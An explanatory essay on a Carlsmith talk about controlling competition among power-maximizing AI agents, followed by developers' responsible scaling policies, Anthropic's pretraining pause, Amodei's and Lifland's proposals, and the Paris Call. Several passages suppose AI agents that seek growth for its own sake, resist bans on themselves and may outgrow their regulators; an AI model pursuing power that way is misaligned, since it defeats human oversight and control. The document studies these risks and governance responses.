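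A power maximizer, which values growth for its own sake, has no such interest in ending the race. It might stop burning galaxies in return for extra territory, but it would never accept a ban on agents like itself, though it might well support a ban on new ones, which would spare it future competitors. A ban therefore has to work against the will of the agents it targets, and for as long as anyone can build another.

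An audience member at the talk suggested tolerating every value system except that of power maximizers. Carlsmith agreed that the problem is smaller if only a narrow range of values is dangerous, but first wanted to check other possible sources of disadvantage, such as competitors that are willing to lie or have no vulnerable people to protect. Another audience member pointed out that the first power maximizers will be partial ones. For example, a sales agent might care mostly about its company's profits and slightly about growth for its own sake. Carlsmith answered that the same limits should apply to anything that pushes the world toward power maximization, which leaves open how much an agent can value growth before the limits apply.

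Inspectors could not apply such a standard today, because nobody can reliably determine an AI system's values. They would have to limit things they can observe, such as computing power, the number of copies or the launch of spacecraft. Those limits would also restrict agents that wanted the computing power to cure diseases.

### What lasting control requires

The enforcer of a ban needs to foresee which agents will become dangerous, survive internal disputes and cope with surprises. It must also keep its values from drifting without freezing them, since Carlsmith wants people to keep learning and changing their minds.

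Small risks of failure add up. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in ten million. A collapse need not be final if the enforcers can restore order, but in space they may not be able to. One commenter on the talk argued that launching probes could be irreversible whether physics gives the advantage in war to attackers or defenders. If attackers have it, distant settlements may later destroy each other. If defenders have it, nobody can rescue the inhabitants of a settlement whose rulers torture them.

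Enforcement also costs something every year. Suppose a cooperative agent and an aggressive one start at the same size, and a rule limits both to 10 percent growth a year. If the cooperative agent alone pays for the inspectors, and this reduces its growth to 9 percent, its rival will be twice its size after 76 years. The rule would then slow the cooperative agent's displacement without preventing it. To avoid this, everyone under the rule would have to share the cost, including agents that never wanted the rule.

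Carlsmith notes that selection operates at many levels at once, so suppressing it among AI systems would not suppress it among the departments that supervise them. A department that seeks larger budgets and wider powers will tend to outgrow one that doesn't, so over many years an organisation set up to guard against power maximizers could become a power maximizer itself.

Even if control is possible, people may not get the kind they hoped for. Carlsmith lists totalitarian rule, incompetence, stagnation and sameness among the likely alternatives, along with the vices of guilds and monopolies, which protect themselves by keeping newcomers out. An authority with enough surveillance to find every hidden data centre can also use it to find dissidents. A limit on growth meant for power maximizers could also suppress a religious community that wants large families, or a company growing quickly because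 its product is good.

Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves power maximizers. When an audience member remarked that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith largely agreed. Antitrust law, for example, forbids particular methods of winning, such as price-fixing, but leaves companies free to want as much money as they like. But it works because governments are much stronger than the companies they regulate, and an AI system might not stay weaker than its regulator.

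A civilisation that limited its own growth could also meet aliens that had not limited theirs. Carlsmith accepts that it would then lose or be drawn into an arms race, but suspects that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

### Can a coalition prevent aggression without coercing?

Suppose a coalition of cooperative agents discovers a power maximizer that bought its computers honestly and has doubled in size every year. The coalition threatens to cut off the maximizer's electricity unless it stops growing. A non-coercive agent may use force to defend itself, but the maximizer has not attacked anyone yet.

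The coalition's best defence rests on the moral baseline, by which a threat coerces an agent only if it would leave that agent worse off than it ought to be. No agent has a right to take everything. If the energy of the solar system belongs to everyone in common, an agent that seizes it as fast as possible is taking what belongs to others, even if it uses no violence. Limiting its share leaves it with all that it was owed. Governments already apply this reasoning to people who have harmed nobody, as when they forbid storing explosives in a block of flats. The defence is stronger if the coalition acts before anyone has built the power maximizer, because an agent that does not exist cannot be coerced, and its would-be builder has no right to expose everyone else to such a risk.

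The opposing argument starts from the same definition. Outgrowing others does not coerce them, however much they lose by it, so the power maximizer has only done what the coalition's members are also allowed to do. The coalition is threatening it because of what it values and what it might do later. Any aggressor could justify a first strike the same way, by predicting that its neighbour will become dangerous. The coalition would also define the fair baseline, judge the case and perhaps keep the territory.

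This objection seems right about destroying or starving an existing agent for its values. It is much weaker against a general rule, such as a limit on anyone's share of the available energy, if the coalition's own members obey the rule and the coalition uses force only after someone breaks it. But the first breach could be an attack that nobody survives. A coalition that wants to remain non-coercive would therefore have to set its limits before any single agent is strong enough to win by breaking them, and set them low enough that no agent can become that strong. If it waits until only a surprise attack would work, it may have to give up either its safety or its principles.

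### What might a world of unrestrained competition contain?

The worse uncontrolled competition would be, the more danger from control is worth accepting. The usual fear is that competition would eliminate everything that doesn't help agents grow, including consciousness, and leave one efficient strategy copied everywhere. It might also cause enormous suffering.

Carlsmith thinks this picture may be too bleak. To expand and beat clever rivals, power maximizers would have to keep learning and inventing, so their world would contain a great deal of knowledge. It might also contain consciousness, if that comes with any mind able to reflect on itself and model its surroundings. Being made of silicon need not rule it out. In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith imagines a person whose brain turns out to be a gold computer, and asks what would change if someone ran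 the same program on a silver one. The silver brain would behave identically and would say it was conscious for the same reasons, since no step in the program depends on the metal. Carlsmith finds this convincing for gold and silver, but accepts that biological brains complicate the argument, because it may be impossible to replace their parts one at a time without changing how they work.

Agents that needed each other might cooperate, and continual adaptation could produce a changing variety of life that is more interesting than a galaxy of identical paperclips. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, remarking that evolution produced the gazelle but missiles are not very beautiful. Strong agents that cooperated with each other would not necessarily be kind to weak ones, and there would still be wars. People might disagree about such a world much as they disagree about wild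 nature.

A thriving economy also would not show whether such a world was good. Markets serve whoever has money, and two unconscious agents that want staples and paperclips could satisfy each other's preferences through trade forever. That would be good if satisfying any preference is good, but it would benefit no one if only conscious beings can benefit from anything.

Suppose a well-governed future is worth 100 and a failed attempt at control produces a tyranny worth nothing. The table shows how likely success must be for attempting control to be better than leaving competition alone.

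| Value of the unrestrained world | If tyranny is worth 0 | If tyranny is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 60 | 60 percent | 73 percent |

These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But two people who agree on how likely control is to go wrong could still disagree about whether to attempt it, because one expects an unrestrained world to be empty and the other expects it to be only harsh. Carlsmith thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that people should not let competition run unchecked.

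### Developers face the same problem

AI developers compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and what they give up to keep pace affects their systems. A company that spends three months making its model more honest may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers have tried to address this by writing policies on when they will hold a model back.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy, first published in 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise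 to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe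 harm.

Such clauses sensibly protect a developer from being displaced while too few others share its standards, as Chassang's pragmatic enforcers protect themselves. But conditional pledges can fail together. If each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of dropping its standards in a given year, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does, which may release the others from their pledges. A false rumour could have the same effect, just as one missing parcel sets off a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first would help with rumours, but not if a rival really had gone ahead.

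Changing a pledge also makes the next one less believable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an early advocate of such pledges replied that they were always meant to work mainly by leading to government policy, and that earlier proposals had generally discussed escape clauses. This is a reasonable defence of the policy's purpose, but it implies that a voluntary pledge was never likely to hold back a developer on its own.

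### A race to the top?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Here human support works through the labour market and influences company decisions that customers never see.

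Amodei admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. That is a poor exchange if the best practices on offer are still inadequate. Mowshowitz also suspects that some applicants praise a practice only because they want the job.

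By September 2026, Amodei had decided that good practices were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to increase models' capabilities more slowly. The November essay proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and roughly employee-level access for evaluators, along with limits on how fast companies may use AI to build more capable AI. It still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

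In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

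The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay gained a median of only 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The estimate is so much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic continued its other research. For the same reason, Anthropic may have lost less of its lead than a six-week delay suggests.

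A short wait that recurs could achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group expects that applying this wait throughout the period in which AI comes to automate its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. A recurring wait is also the kind of handicap that does the most damage to a developer that accepts it alone, which is a good reason to require it of all developers by law.

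Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but would keep export controls. Much therefore depends on whether both governments would like to end the arms race or at least one prefers to keep racing.

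Amodei's proposals also raise the problem of who should write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial rivalry leads to a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting every company's speed can protect the leading company, which is a reason to have someone else set the limits rather than to reject them. Lifland expects many disputed decisions but still supports giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases, because the alternative is to trust the companies to judge themselves.

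### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which governments and developers signed a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Cohere, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). A version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI.

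Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, to support independent testing where appropriate, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to work on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

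The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. It does not require signatories to stop doing anything that rivals outside the agreement may continue, so it leaves the race much as it was. Its promises about comparable tests and incident reports may be more useful, because developers would need them to check each other's compliance with a real limit.
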